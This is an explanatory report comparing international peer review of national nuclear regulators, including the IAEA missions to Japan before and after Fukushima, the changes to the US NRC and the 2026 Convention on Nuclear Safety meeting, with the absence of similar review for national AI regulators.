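# International checks on national AI regulators, and the comparison with nuclear safety

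## Why nuclear regulators are reviewed from abroad and AI regulators are not

A nuclear regulator is the public body that licenses and inspects a country's reactors and can order one to shut down. An AI regulator can give orders to the companies that make or use artificial intelligence. Both have power over an industry with money and political allies, which raises the question of who checks the regulator. Parliaments, courts and auditors do some of this checking at home. Nuclear regulators are also reviewed from abroad. Experienced regulators from other states visit, compare the country's law and practice with agreed standards, and report what falls short. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, organises these missions and counts 149 of them from 2006 to 2024. Most states with reactors have also joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty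 under which they report to each other.

AI regulators have no equivalent of the foreign reviews that nuclear regulators undergo, although their decisions can matter a great deal abroad. The most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, come mostly from the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Each must govern models from companies it cannot license or tax. A hospital in Nairobi or a bank in Santiago that uses such a model depends on oversight that its own government does not run.

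### What makes a regulator independent

Regulatory independence is a regulator's ability to decide on safety without improper pressure from the industry it oversees or from the government. Only improper pressure counts, because no regulator is fully separate from the state. In its safety guide on organising and staffing a regulator, the IAEA acknowledges that a regulator works within national law and a national budget and cannot be absolutely independent. But it can have enough freedom to reach a safety judgement and enforce it, even when someone powerful would prefer a different one.

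Part of a regulator's independence comes from law. A statute has to give the regulator its mandate and powers, and it can protect individual decisions, for instance by requiring the regulator to publish them with the technical reasons. Funding matters as much. The IAEA accepts that industry fees may contribute to the budget, but the budget should not depend on fines, and ministries that promote nuclear power should have no say in approving it. Appointments are harder to separate from politics. The Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* notes that the president names the members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Senate confirms them, so the commission has never been wholly independent of politics.

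Expertise is a less obvious condition, and probably the hardest for AI regulators to meet. A regulator whose staff cannot follow a company's safety argument has to trust the company, regardless of the regulator's legal powers. The IAEA lets regulators hire outside advisers, provided the advisers have no conflict of interest and the regulator's own staff can judge the advice.

Industry tends to put pressure on regulators through people and information. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, found that over half the regulators it examined place no restrictions on the jobs their professional staff hold before or after working there, so staff can move back and forth between the regulator and the firms. Governments exert pressure through budgets, appointments and the political calendar. Pressure from government deserves particular suspicion in the case of AI. Schwab and colleagues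 observe that much national AI policy aims to secure a fair share of the benefits through computing power, skills and industrial strategy, and that many governments find this the more pressing part of AI policy. These governments are in a similar position to an energy ministry that wants more reactors.

A regulator's legal independence can also differ from its independence in practice. In the IAEA's *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (2003), a group of senior safety advisers wrote that the principles need a place in law and then systematic follow-up in the regulator's daily work. Criteria for assessing AI oversight exist too, but they tend to focus on legal independence. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades an oversight body on its legal authority and its independence from political and corporate influence. The scale runs from no specified independence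 to statutory guarantees with rule-making, investigative and enforcement powers. The grades use phrases such as "vague statements" and "clear provisions", which suit the text of a law better than a regulator's conduct. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent panel to judge AI companies' answers about who can stop their work, and applies a more direct test to the panel's own members by asking who can remove them and who pays them. A regulator could pass both papers' tests and still be timid in its daily work.

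Someone has to check how the regulator behaves. The IAEA's guide lists domestic options, including hearings before legislative committees, appeals to courts and an independent auditor, and it treats peer review as a useful addition. Unlike many domestic reviewers, foreign peers have done the job themselves, and their careers do not depend on the host country's ministers. But they can share their profession's blind spots, and may go easy on a colleague who will later review them.

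### Standards, peer review and safeguards

The IAEA has several jobs that people outside the nuclear field often confuse. One is writing safety standards, which range from broad principles to detailed guides, such as one on staffing a regulator. Each state remains responsible for safety.

In a peer review, senior regulators from other countries examine a country's regulator against agreed standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs such reviews through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). A review takes place when a government asks for one, and the visiting team can recommend changes but cannot order them.

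States have far less choice about safeguards, the IAEA inspections that check whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons. As The Jerusalem Post explains, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material and accept inspections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a method that resembles an audit. Accounts track all the nuclear material on a state's territory, seals and cameras show whether anyone has tampered with it between visits, and inspectors come on a schedule or at short notice. If the agency still lacks enough information, it can start a special inspection. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, adds that the agency compares each state's declarations with inspectors' findings and open sources, and draws a conclusion about the state roughly once a year.

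Safeguards inspectors and peer reviewers do very different jobs, even when they visit the same nuclear power station. IAEA inspectors regularly enter nuclear plants in the European Union to make sure that no material falls into the wrong hands, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* (2026). They do not assess whether the operator runs the reactor safely, or whether the national regulator would notice if it did not. A country could account for all its plutonium and still have an ineffective safety regulator. The two jobs are easily confused. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits the IAEA with "rigorous inspections" in nuclear safety, although the inspections that states must accept belong to safeguards.

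People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually mean safeguards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) names the safeguards regime as the model that writers on international AI governance cite most. An article in Lawfare tests the idea against Iran, Syria and Russia, all cases about verifying that states keep agreements. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Supporters of the idea want to borrow functions such as safety standards, safeguards, technical research and cooperation, but Hatz does not list peer review of regulators among them. Other works in the review cover domestic safety regulation and treat bodies such as the NRC as possible blueprints. These works focus on how to build a good AI regulator. The question of who would then examine that regulator, which peer review addresses,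 has had much less attention.

The comparison with nuclear safety holds up better for peer review of regulators than for safeguards inspections. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* raises a serious objection to safeguards for AI: an inspector can count centrifuges or measure isotopes without being as capable as the people who run the plant, but judging what a model can do requires capability comparable to the developer's. Peer reviewers avoid part of this problem because they can check whether a regulator has legal powers, a protected budget and enough qualified staff without testing any model. But they would also have to assess whether the regulator's technical judgements were sound, and the same objection applies to that task.

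### From the training site to the user

If a developer headquartered in country A rents a data centre in country B and has a user in country C, each country has some control over the model at some point, but some have much more than others.

Training happens in country B, where the authorities can inspect the building and the chips inside it. Country A is the home state, whose law governs the developer directly, and it can order tests, a report or a delay if its law provides for them. An order has the most effect during training, because training fixes the capabilities that every product built on the model inherits. Hatz describes a body of work that favours control over chips because they are tangible and their supply chain is concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies a limit to this approach. Financial regulators work through banks, but a company can run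 chips on its own premises, without an intermediary that a regulator could put pressure on.

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable machines can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The developer's choice of what to do with the file determines most of what regulators can do afterwards.

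The developer may publish the model's weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. Country A can then order the developer to remove the file from its own site and hold back the next version, but it cannot recall the copies. Country C can still forbid its hospitals to use the model and prosecute people who commit crimes with it, but anyone with a copy can run it in private. According to Hatz's review, this risk has no direct nuclear parallel and could also undermine controls on hardware.

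The developer may instead keep the weights and offer a hosted model, which users reach over the internet and which runs on machines the developer controls or contracts for. It can then change the model, refuse a customer or switch the service off, so an order from A to the developer can protect users everywhere, including those in C. Country C is mostly limited to telling network operators to block the service, fining the developer's local branch if there is one, and placing duties on local companies that build on the model.

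Schwab and colleagues found that duties in their twenty jurisdictions fall mostly on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms already supervised for other reasons. Outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions requires a model's developer to evaluate it. One of their examples, sexual images of children, shows the resulting gap. Whether a model can produce such images depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images can appear wherever the model is available. Country C can punish the person who makes them but has no say in how the model is trained.

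Nearly everything involved in running and regulating a reactor is in one country, including the building, the fuel, the operator's staff and the regulator's inspectors. An order to shut the reactor down has to go to only one place.

| | Reactor | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One site | Data centres, possibly in several countries | Wherever someone keeps a copy |
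| Who can stop it | The national regulator | The developer, or its home state by an order to the developer | Nobody, once copies have spread |
| What crosses the border | Radioactive material, after an accident | The service itself, in normal use | The model itself |
| What another state can do | Prepare for an accident and press the host state | Block or restrict access at home | Restrict use at home |

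The third row contains the main argument for foreign review. Countries near a reactor depend on a regulator they don't control, so they have good reason to care whether it does its job well. With a hosted AI model, every country that has users is in this position, and it is exposed during normal operation as well as after an accident. On this argument, the case for outside scrutiny of the home state's regulator looks stronger for AI than for nuclear power.

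The argument for international review is somewhat weaker for AI because a country that distrusts a foreign regulator can block a model's website, whereas a reactor's neighbours cannot block a radioactive cloud. But the country then loses the model's benefits too, and it is still exposed to cyberattacks that someone in another country carries out with the model's help. Blocking therefore does not replace a competent regulator in the model's home state.

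### Regulators and safety institutes

Governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks but usually lack a regulator's power to give orders. Some now use other names, and a number of them cooperate in an international network. An institute may find that a model gives dangerous help with a weapon and tell the developer and its own government, whereas a regulator with the right powers could forbid the release. Almost every evaluation body in Schwab and colleagues' sample began without power to act on its findings.

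The difference limits what nuclear-style peer review could examine. The IAEA's guide lists writing regulations, licensing, assessment, inspection and enforcement among a regulator's core functions. A typical AI institute does something like the assessment but not much of the rest, so reviewers would have little to examine for most of these functions. They could still judge its tests, its staff and its freedom to report bad news.

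Nobody reviews AI regulators from abroad, partly because many countries do not have much of a regulator to review. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, and four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates older than general-purpose AI. States also have not agreed on what makes a good AI regulator in any document with anything like the standing of the IAEA's standards, so a visiting team would have little to compare a regulator against except practice in its members' own countries.

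Political attention has gone to AI models rather than to their regulators. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a multilateral framework within a year and for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Other countries would learn something about a model from an independent test, but not whether the home state's regulator can interpret the result or is free to act on it.

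The nuclear industry's greater age may also explain part of the difference. Nuclear power stations had supplied electricity for about half a century when the IAEA merged several overlapping review services into the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) in 2006.

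## IAEA review missions to Japan and the United States

The first full-scope IRRS mission went to France in 2006. Japan hosted one in June 2007, less than four years before three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi. Japan has since abolished the regulator that the mission examined, created a new one and invited the IAEA back three times, so its experience is probably the best test of what foreign review can achieve. The United States hosted a mission in 2010 and a follow-up in 2014. Its experience bears instead on how long a review stays useful once a government changes the conditions under which the regulator works.

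### How a mission works

The government that requests a mission also chooses its scope. The IAEA team's report, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), records that Japan asked for a review of power reactors only, which excluded research reactors, fuel factories and waste stores. Japan also left out radiation protection. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), asked the team to look at how it informed the public as well.

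Before the main team travels, the regulator assesses itself. NISA completed an IAEA questionnaire comparing Japanese law and practice with the IAEA's safety standards, and sent it to the reviewers with a large file of laws, guides and internal documents. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the standards bind only the IAEA in its own work and states that receive IAEA assistance under an agreement. Many other states use them as templates, while Japan and others write rules to suit their own traditions. A government that asks for a review therefore lets foreign reviewers assess it against standards it may never have adopted.

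A small group then makes a preparatory visit. In February 2007 three outside experts and two IAEA officials spent four days in Tokyo, where they checked whether the self-assessment was complete and looked for issues for the main mission to take up. They wanted "sufficient contact with reality" through meetings with local inspectors, plant operators, local governments and non-governmental organisations. The two sides then agreed on a list of meetings. Those that took place were with official bodies, a power company, the companies' federation and an industry institute, and the report's list of visits includes no local government or non-governmental organisation.

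The main mission brought ten experts from nine countries to Japan for six days. André-Claude Lacoste, head of the French regulator, led the team with Jukka Laaksonen of Finland as deputy. The others came from Canada, China, France, Germany, Mexico, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team spent the first three days on presentations and discussions with Japanese officials. On Thursday some members went to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a nuclear power station owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), to watch inspectors at work, while others held interviews in Tokyo. At 12:30 on Friday the team gave NISA its draft report. Japanese officials had the afternoon to study it, and the two sides went through their comments before the team presented its conclusions on Saturday.

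Each finding is a recommendation, which marks a gap between the host's practice and the standards; a suggestion, which proposes an improvement; or a good practice, which other regulators might copy. Above each finding, the reviewers quote the paragraph of the standards it is based on. They gave NISA 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions, and identified 17 good practices. The report opens with a notice against comparing such numbers between countries, because they do not measure how good a regulator is.

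The IAEA sends its final report to the government, which decides whether to publish it. Japan received its report almost six months after the 2007 mission, though about three months has been usual since. The IAEA cannot start a follow-up on its own, but the host government can later ask for one. Another team then reviews the earlier recommendations and suggestions and marks each as open or closed.

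The IAEA describes the service as a way for regulators to learn from each other and "neither an inspection nor an audit". IRRS reviewers mostly see what the host has prepared, in areas the host has selected, whereas an auditor would normally decide what to examine and an inspector might arrive unannounced. The reviewers depend on their own experience to notice what is missing.

### The 2007 verdict on independence

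NISA dated from a 2001 reorganisation of the Japanese government. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* recounts that the reorganisation made one ministry, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), responsible for both energy supply and nuclear safety. The government set up NISA within METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which planned the national energy supply and managed nuclear policy.

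The IAEA standard in force in 2007 called for a regulator "effectively independent" of organisations that promote nuclear technology. NISA's position within METI was an obvious problem, and the reviewers described it accurately. They wrote that METI and the energy agency promoted nuclear energy, and that the METI minister delegated NISA's responsibility to it. They added that Japanese law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion.

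The team then concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency, as the standard required. Its only advice on this point was that legislation could reflect this more clearly in future, and the appendix of findings repeats the same wording. The team also gave high priority to five matters, including staffing and relations with industry, but not NISA's independence from the ministry.

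This verdict looks poor after Fukushima, but some of its weaknesses were visible at the time. The team assessed NISA's independence from the energy agency, although the same minister oversaw both and signed the reactor licences. It also learned that some of NISA's staff had joined METI after university and would work in several of its departments during their careers, which gave them a reason not to upset future colleagues. The reviewers discussed this rotation as a loss of expertise, which they suggested might be only temporary in some cases.

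The team had the impression that NISA tended to direct and overrule the power companies when it should have listened to them, and suggested that the two sides develop more mutual understanding and trust. It also praised NISA's programme for managing relations with companies and the public as best practice.

In June 2011 The Japan Times reported that an IAEA team sent to study the Fukushima accident had told Japan to preserve regulatory independence and clear roles, and that Japan had received the same advice from the IAEA in 2007. This only partly matches the 2007 mission's findings. The reviewers did recommend that Japan clarify the division of work between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that advised the government and double-checked NISA's licensing. But they found NISA's independence from the ministry acceptable and suggested only a change in wording. They had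 the main facts when they accepted this arrangement, contrary to the article's implication that foreign experts had spotted the problem and Japan had ignored them.

### From the review to the accident

The reviewers were right on other matters, but Japan did nothing. They recommended that NISA's inspectors have authority to enter a plant at any time, interview people and ask for documents. Japanese law allowed this only during prescribed inspection periods. In January 2016 Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator helping a later IAEA team, said that the 2007 mission had raised the inspection issue and that Japan had never acted on it (Yamaguchi, 2016, *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*).

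Another piece of advice was more relevant to what went wrong at Fukushima. The team suggested that NISA continue to develop a systematic approach to accidents beyond a reactor's design basis, the set of events it is designed to withstand, with more use of risk analysis and planning for severe accidents. The advice was sound, but it was the eighth of 18 suggestions and was worded as encouragement to carry on, so a busy official could easily have read it as approval.

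Japan did not ask for a follow-up, which would have forced NISA to account for its progress. *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (Morimoto and Sawada, 2021), an article by two Japanese nuclear specialists first published in Japanese in late 2011, contains this complaint. It also notes that NISA changed its director general about every two years. Its list of appointments shows that Kenkichi Hirose, who received the team in late June 2007, had a successor by July, five months before the final report came out, and that another director general took over in 2009. Also in July 2007, a strong earthquake hit Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the plant the reviewers had just visited, and caused a fire, a radiation leak and a shutdown. NISA probably had little attention to spare for a management review.

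On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, another TEPCO plant. Its reactors lost electric power and then cooling. A professor and energy policy expert told The Japan Times that NISA had accepted TEPCO's estimate that the plant needed to be ready for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. The actual wave was far higher. A NISA spokesman admitted that the regulator had failed to make TEPCO build sufficient defences.

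Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission to investigate. The commission's report describes it as the first independent commission the Diet had ever chartered (NAIIC, 2012). Its findings on NISA, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, contrast sharply with the reviewers' impression of an overbearing regulator. NISA had told the power companies that they need not consider a station blackout, the loss of a plant's normal and emergency alternating-current power, because it was improbable. It then asked the companies to write the report explaining why they need not consider it.

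The commission got its evidence of this by using its legal power to demand documents, after NISA failed to answer several requests. An IRRS team has no such power. Ten visitors working in a foreign language from a self-assessment and interviews had little chance of finding an arrangement that the regulator wanted to hide. None of the 28 recommendations and suggestions from 2007 mentions station blackout.

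The rules themselves were still open to inspection. According to Morimoto and Sawada, the Japanese guide had covered only short blackouts, of about 30 minutes, since 1977. The United States introduced stricter requirements in 1988, after which all its plants could withstand a blackout of more than four hours. Japan debated a similar change but left the matter to the companies. The 2007 team included an American regulator, who could in principle have compared the two countries' rules.

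A sharper review would not necessarily have prevented the accident. Morimoto and Sawada doubt that even a formal requirement to plan for long blackouts would have done so, although they think it would have helped the operators respond. Peer review can more fairly be criticized for giving Japan a broadly reassuring account of a regulator that, according to the Diet commission's evidence, was letting the industry write its own exemptions.

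### Reviews of the new regulator

In September 2012, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is outside the economy ministry. The NRA hosted a full mission in January 2016 and a follow-up in January 2020. Both had larger teams and a much wider scope than NISA's review.

| | 2007 mission | 2016 mission | 2020 follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | NISA | NRA | NRA |
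| Outside experts | 10 from 9 countries | 19 from 17 countries | 12 from 11 countries |
| Length | 6 days | 12 days | 8 days |
| Main scope | Power reactors | Power and research reactors, fuel, waste, radiation sources, emergency preparedness | Mostly the 2016 areas, plus transport |
| Result | 10 recommendations, 18 suggestions | 13 recommendations, 13 suggestions | 10 recommendations and 12 suggestions closed; 5 new recommendations and 1 new suggestion |

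The 2016 team found that the NRA had shown independence and transparency since its creation, according to the IAEA (2016). It praised the speed of the reforms and the new requirements on natural hazards and severe accidents. It also told the NRA to attract more experienced staff and the Japanese authorities to change the law on inspections. Philippe Jamet, a commissioner of the French regulator, led the team. He had given the closing remarks at the 2007 mission, when he was an IAEA director.

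Jamet was blunter about inspections than his predecessors. According to Yamaguchi, he told reporters that inspectors should be free to enter any part of any plant whenever they chose. The formal recommendation went to the government because the NRA could not change the law itself.

This time Japan moved quickly. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Japan* (2020) says the NRA formed a study team soon after the mission and chose the American reactor oversight system as its model. Under that system, inspectors use performance data and their own findings to decide what to inspect more closely, whereas the old Japanese method relied on prescriptive checklists. The Diet passed the necessary law on 7 April 2017, about fifteen months after the mission and nearly ten years after the first recommendation. The NRA sent staff to the United States for training and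 tried out the new method at Japanese plants. The IAEA (2020) reported that by the time of the follow-up, inspectors had the right to inspect unannounced at any time.

A recommendation can be closed before the work is finished, however. The follow-up team closed one on decommissioning while the NRA was still working out the criteria for releasing old sites from control. The team said it was confident in the outcome. This is reasonable for a regulator with a good record, but it again relies on trust, and a later check is needed to show whether that trust was justified.

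The host also kept its influence over the scope. The 2020 review left out the work then under way at the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi site but included transport safety at the government's request. The team's advice on industry was similar to that of 2007. Its leader, Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian regulator, encouraged the NRA to talk more with the companies and said that frequent, open communication did not compromise independence. The IAEA standards call for a relationship that is frank and open but also formal. Regular meetings with a proper record differ from the conduct exposed by the Diet commission, in which a regulator had arranged an exemption in private, although the commission's findings might have led a Japanese reader to doubt Jammal's assurance.

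A further mission visited Japan from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and the IAEA sent its report on 6 May (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2026, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*). Japan's ambassador had already told the IAEA's board on 2 March that the mission had confirmed a stronger regulatory framework (Kaifu, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). Governments evidently value a favourable verdict, which gives them a reason to invite reviewers and presumably also to choose a scope in which they expect to do well.

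### The United States regulator since 2025

An IRRS team reviewed the NRC, the American regulator whose inspection system Japan adopted, in October 2010. The team made 2 recommendations and 20 suggestions, and identified 25 good practices. A follow-up team found in 2014 that the NRC had dealt with most of the recommendations and suggestions. The IAEA's warning about comparing such figures applies here, even though these look better than Japan's.

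At that time, US law gave the five commissioners fixed five-year terms and allowed a president to dismiss one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Presidents choose the commissioners, but this protection meant a commissioner could make a safety decision the White House disliked and stay in office.

President Donald Trump changed this position during 2025. In February he ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit significant draft regulations to the White House for review and to follow the president's and attorney general's reading of the law. In May he issued an order specific to the NRC, which gave the commission eighteen months to decide on applications for new reactors and told it to rewrite its regulations and reconsider the risk model behind its radiation limits. The order also set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. In June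 he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, who said the president had given no cause.

The NRC still decides on individual licences, and nothing in the orders told inspectors to overlook defects. But the White House gained a say in the commission's rules before publication, and the remaining commissioners saw that a colleague could lose his post without a stated reason. Supporters of the orders argue that voters should be able to hold a president responsible for what regulators do, and that an overcautious NRC has made nuclear power needlessly slow and expensive to build. This is a serious case for changing the rules, but a weaker one for letting the official who set the expansion target also remove the people who judge whether each new reactor is safe. The 2007 team in Tokyo should have raised a similar concern about the METI minister.

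The Supreme Court has since made it easier for the president to dismiss regulators. On 29 June 2026, it ruled six to three in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, the competition and consumer protection regulator, striking down a 91-year-old precedent that had stopped presidents from removing members of independent agencies (Hsu and Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*). Kettl (2026), in *Slaughter and the expansion of presidential power*, called this the end of a century of independence for federal regulators. Critics warned that the president could use the ruling against the NRC (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). The limits on dismissal in the NRC's own statute probably no longer protect commissioners much.

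The last IRRS team had left Washington eleven years before these changes began. Its findings described a commission whose members had secure terms, so they cannot show whether the regulator still meets the standard now that its legal position has changed. Only a new mission could show that, and the United States would have to request one from the IAEA.

American regulators still review others. The 2025 team in China included both Americans and Russians. Teams in Japan were similarly mixed, with a Chinese regulator taking part in 2007 and a Russian in 2016. Rival governments can evidently cooperate on reviewing a safety regulator, at least when the host invites them.

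### Ignored advice or slow reform

Japan's experience can be used to argue both against and for peer review. A critic could say that peer review fails because the host can limit or ignore it. Japan chose a narrow scope in 2007, did not change the inspection law and never invited the team back to check. A defender could reply that the recommendation on inspectors' access eventually became law, and that Japanese reformers could cite the IAEA's standards.

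The pessimist is right about the follow-up and the inspection law. The narrow scope explains less than it seems to, because Japan had asked the team to review power stations, and Fukushima Daiichi was one. The team examined the regulator responsible for such plants and accepted its position inside the ministry. Greater powers over the host country would not have corrected that mistake, but reviewers more willing to embarrass a colleague might have.

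The evidence that international reviews help is stronger from 2011 onwards. The Japan Times described the plan to separate NISA from METI as a response to the IAEA's call for a more independent regime. The ruling party could point to an international standard that Japan plainly did not meet, even though IAEA reviewers had said in 2007 that it did. After 2016, a specific recommendation on inspections helped a willing regulator obtain a specific change in the law. No one can know how much of this would have happened without the accident, but the same recommendation had produced nothing while NISA was in charge.

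Morimoto and Sawada held up Sweden, where an outside review took place without a disaster, as an example to Japan. In 1992 a valve opened by mistake at the Barsebäck plant, and the escaping steam broke up insulation that partly blocked the inlet to an emergency cooling pump. No country's safety reviews had considered this possibility. The head of the Swedish regulator, which had approved the plant, asked the government for an outside review of the agency's competence. The reviewers included former NRC executives, French and Finnish nuclear experts and specialists in aircraft safety. They judged the agency's work to be good but found that many of its procedures were not written down, and the agency built a proper management system as a result.

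The optimistic view therefore seems closer to the truth, but foreign review helps mainly when a regulator wants to improve or reformers already have some power. Because missions depend on a request, governments with the most to hide can avoid them by not asking. Since 2009, European Union law has limited this choice by requiring member states to invite an international peer review of their nuclear regulators at least once every ten years.

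## The Convention on Nuclear Safety and its 2026 review meeting

A state outside the European Union can postpone an IRRS mission indefinitely. But almost every country with a nuclear power plant has accepted a legal duty, under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, to account for its regulator to other governments. The treaty grew out of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which first led to a narrower agreement on warning other countries of accidents.

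### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats began asking questions. Governments downwind had lost about two days in which they could have tested milk, handed out iodine tablets or told people to stay indoors.

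Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted a treaty meant to stop states from staying silent about nuclear accidents. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), as published by the Centre for International Law, requires a state that has a nuclear accident to "forthwith notify" the IAEA and the countries that the accident may affect. The state must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the radioactive release, the weather and any protective measures. Each party must also keep a contact point available at all hours. States have no comparable duty to warn each other about a serious accident with an AI model.

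The duty to notify applies only if radioactive material may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The treaty sets no numerical threshold, so the government that has had the accident decides whether it must notify, and it may want to play the accident down. Notification is optional for lesser accidents. If two governments cannot settle a dispute about the treaty within a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states can opt out of this when they join.

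A warning limits the harm from an accident, but preventing accidents depends on how each country runs and regulates its plants. Governments did not agree on a treaty about this, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until June 1994. American officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the treaty's main purpose was to get developing countries and countries with unsafe Soviet-designed reactors to commit to improvements (GAO, *Nuclear Safety*, 2010).

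### What the treaty requires

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) sets out duties for countries with civil nuclear power plants on land. It does not cover research or naval reactors. Each party must have safety rules, a licensing system, inspections, and enforcement, up to revoking a licence. A party planning a new plant must consult neighbouring parties that the plant could affect and, if they ask, give them enough information to make their own assessment.

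Article 8 requires each party to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. It also requires "an effective separation between the functions" of the regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. This requirement applies to functions, and does not clearly forbid a regulator and a promotional agency from answering to the same minister. Japan was a party to the convention while its old regulator, NISA, was part of the economy ministry. Article 8 also does not cover how a government appoints and dismisses regulators, so it is a poor guide to whether the changes at the American NRC since 2025 are acceptable.

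The duty to deal with unsafe old plants is similarly loose. Under Article 6, a party "shall" make all reasonably practicable improvements as a matter of urgency. If it cannot bring a plant up to standard, it "should" carry out plans to shut the plant down as soon as practically possible, but the timing may take account of energy needs and the economic impact. A government can cite these factors to justify keeping an old reactor running.

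No inspector checks whether what a party reports about itself is true, and the treaty contains no sanctions. Parties that disagree about what the treaty means must consult each other at a meeting, and it provides no court or arbitrator, so its terms are weaker than those of the early notification treaty. The drafters acknowledged this in the preamble, which calls the treaty an "incentive Convention" and commits the parties to fundamental principles instead of detailed standards.

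### The three-year cycle

The convention relies on its parties to review each other. About nineteen months before each review meeting, the parties divide themselves into country groups and elect officers for each group, who must come from countries outside it. Every party then writes a national report on how it meets its obligations, due seven and a half months before the meeting. Other parties can submit written questions until four months before the meeting, and the country has until one month before to answer them, according to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024).

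One of the officers, the rapporteur, drafts a review report on each country before the meeting. At the meeting, the country gives a presentation and takes further questions, and the group then agrees on the text. The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) say that only full members of the group take part in the final agreement, and that the report should include points of disagreement. They also recommend that each country's regulator lead its delegation, with the power companies taking part where appropriate. The discussions are confidential.

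Sweden's regulator has published the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026) on its website. The report lists fourteen countries in the review group, including Russia, Austria, Singapore and Sweden itself. The group agreed on the report by consensus, so Sweden had to consent to the findings about itself. Only four of the fourteen countries have nuclear power plants. Five had sent no written questions to any country, and two of those five did not attend the meeting in Vienna.

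The report is still fairly specific. Groups record "Challenges", which are difficult issues or weaknesses, and "Suggestions", which are areas for improvement. In 2022 an IRRS mission found that the Swedish regulator was short of staff in important roles, and the previous review meeting made this a Challenge. The regulator has since grown from 315 employees at the end of 2023 to 394 at the end of 2025. The group closed that Challenge and opened another, about whether the regulator can license new reactors while supervising the old ones. The group also asked the government to adopt a national strategy on nuclear skills.

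A finding from a voluntary mission can therefore come up again at a meeting that the country has to attend. The treaty may not deserve much credit for the extra staff, because Sweden wants to build as many as ten large reactors by 2045 and needs people to license them. The 2007 mission to Japan had no follow-up. Other parties could have raised its findings at the 2008 review meeting, but whether any did is confidential. GAO found that Japan had posted its national report for the 2005 meeting on the IAEA's public website, but not the one for 2008.

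### The meeting of April 2026

The tenth review meeting took place in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. The treaty then had 98 parties: 97 states and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) says that 87 of them attended, and eight of those gave no presentation. Thirteen parties submitted no national report, and another eleven, including China, submitted theirs late. Thirty-three parties asked no written questions.

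These figures overstate the problem. Thirty-seven parties have nuclear power plants, counting those under construction or permanently shut down, and all of them submitted a report, attended and gave a presentation. The countries that sent no report or stayed away have no plants, and many are poor. Of the 33 that asked no questions, only Mexico had a plant in operation. The absence of countries without reactors still matters, because they have the least reason to be lenient with countries that have them. The summary describes the number of parties that only partly met their obligations as relatively high, and notes that the presidents of the previous two meetings raised the same issue.

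The remaining 65 parties submitted 5,481 questions, an average of 84 each. Countries answered 5,246 on time and 156 late, and left 79 unanswered. Bangladesh, Lebanon and Tunisia did not respond to the questions they received. Bangladesh's failure to respond is the most worrying, because it was building its first nuclear power plant.

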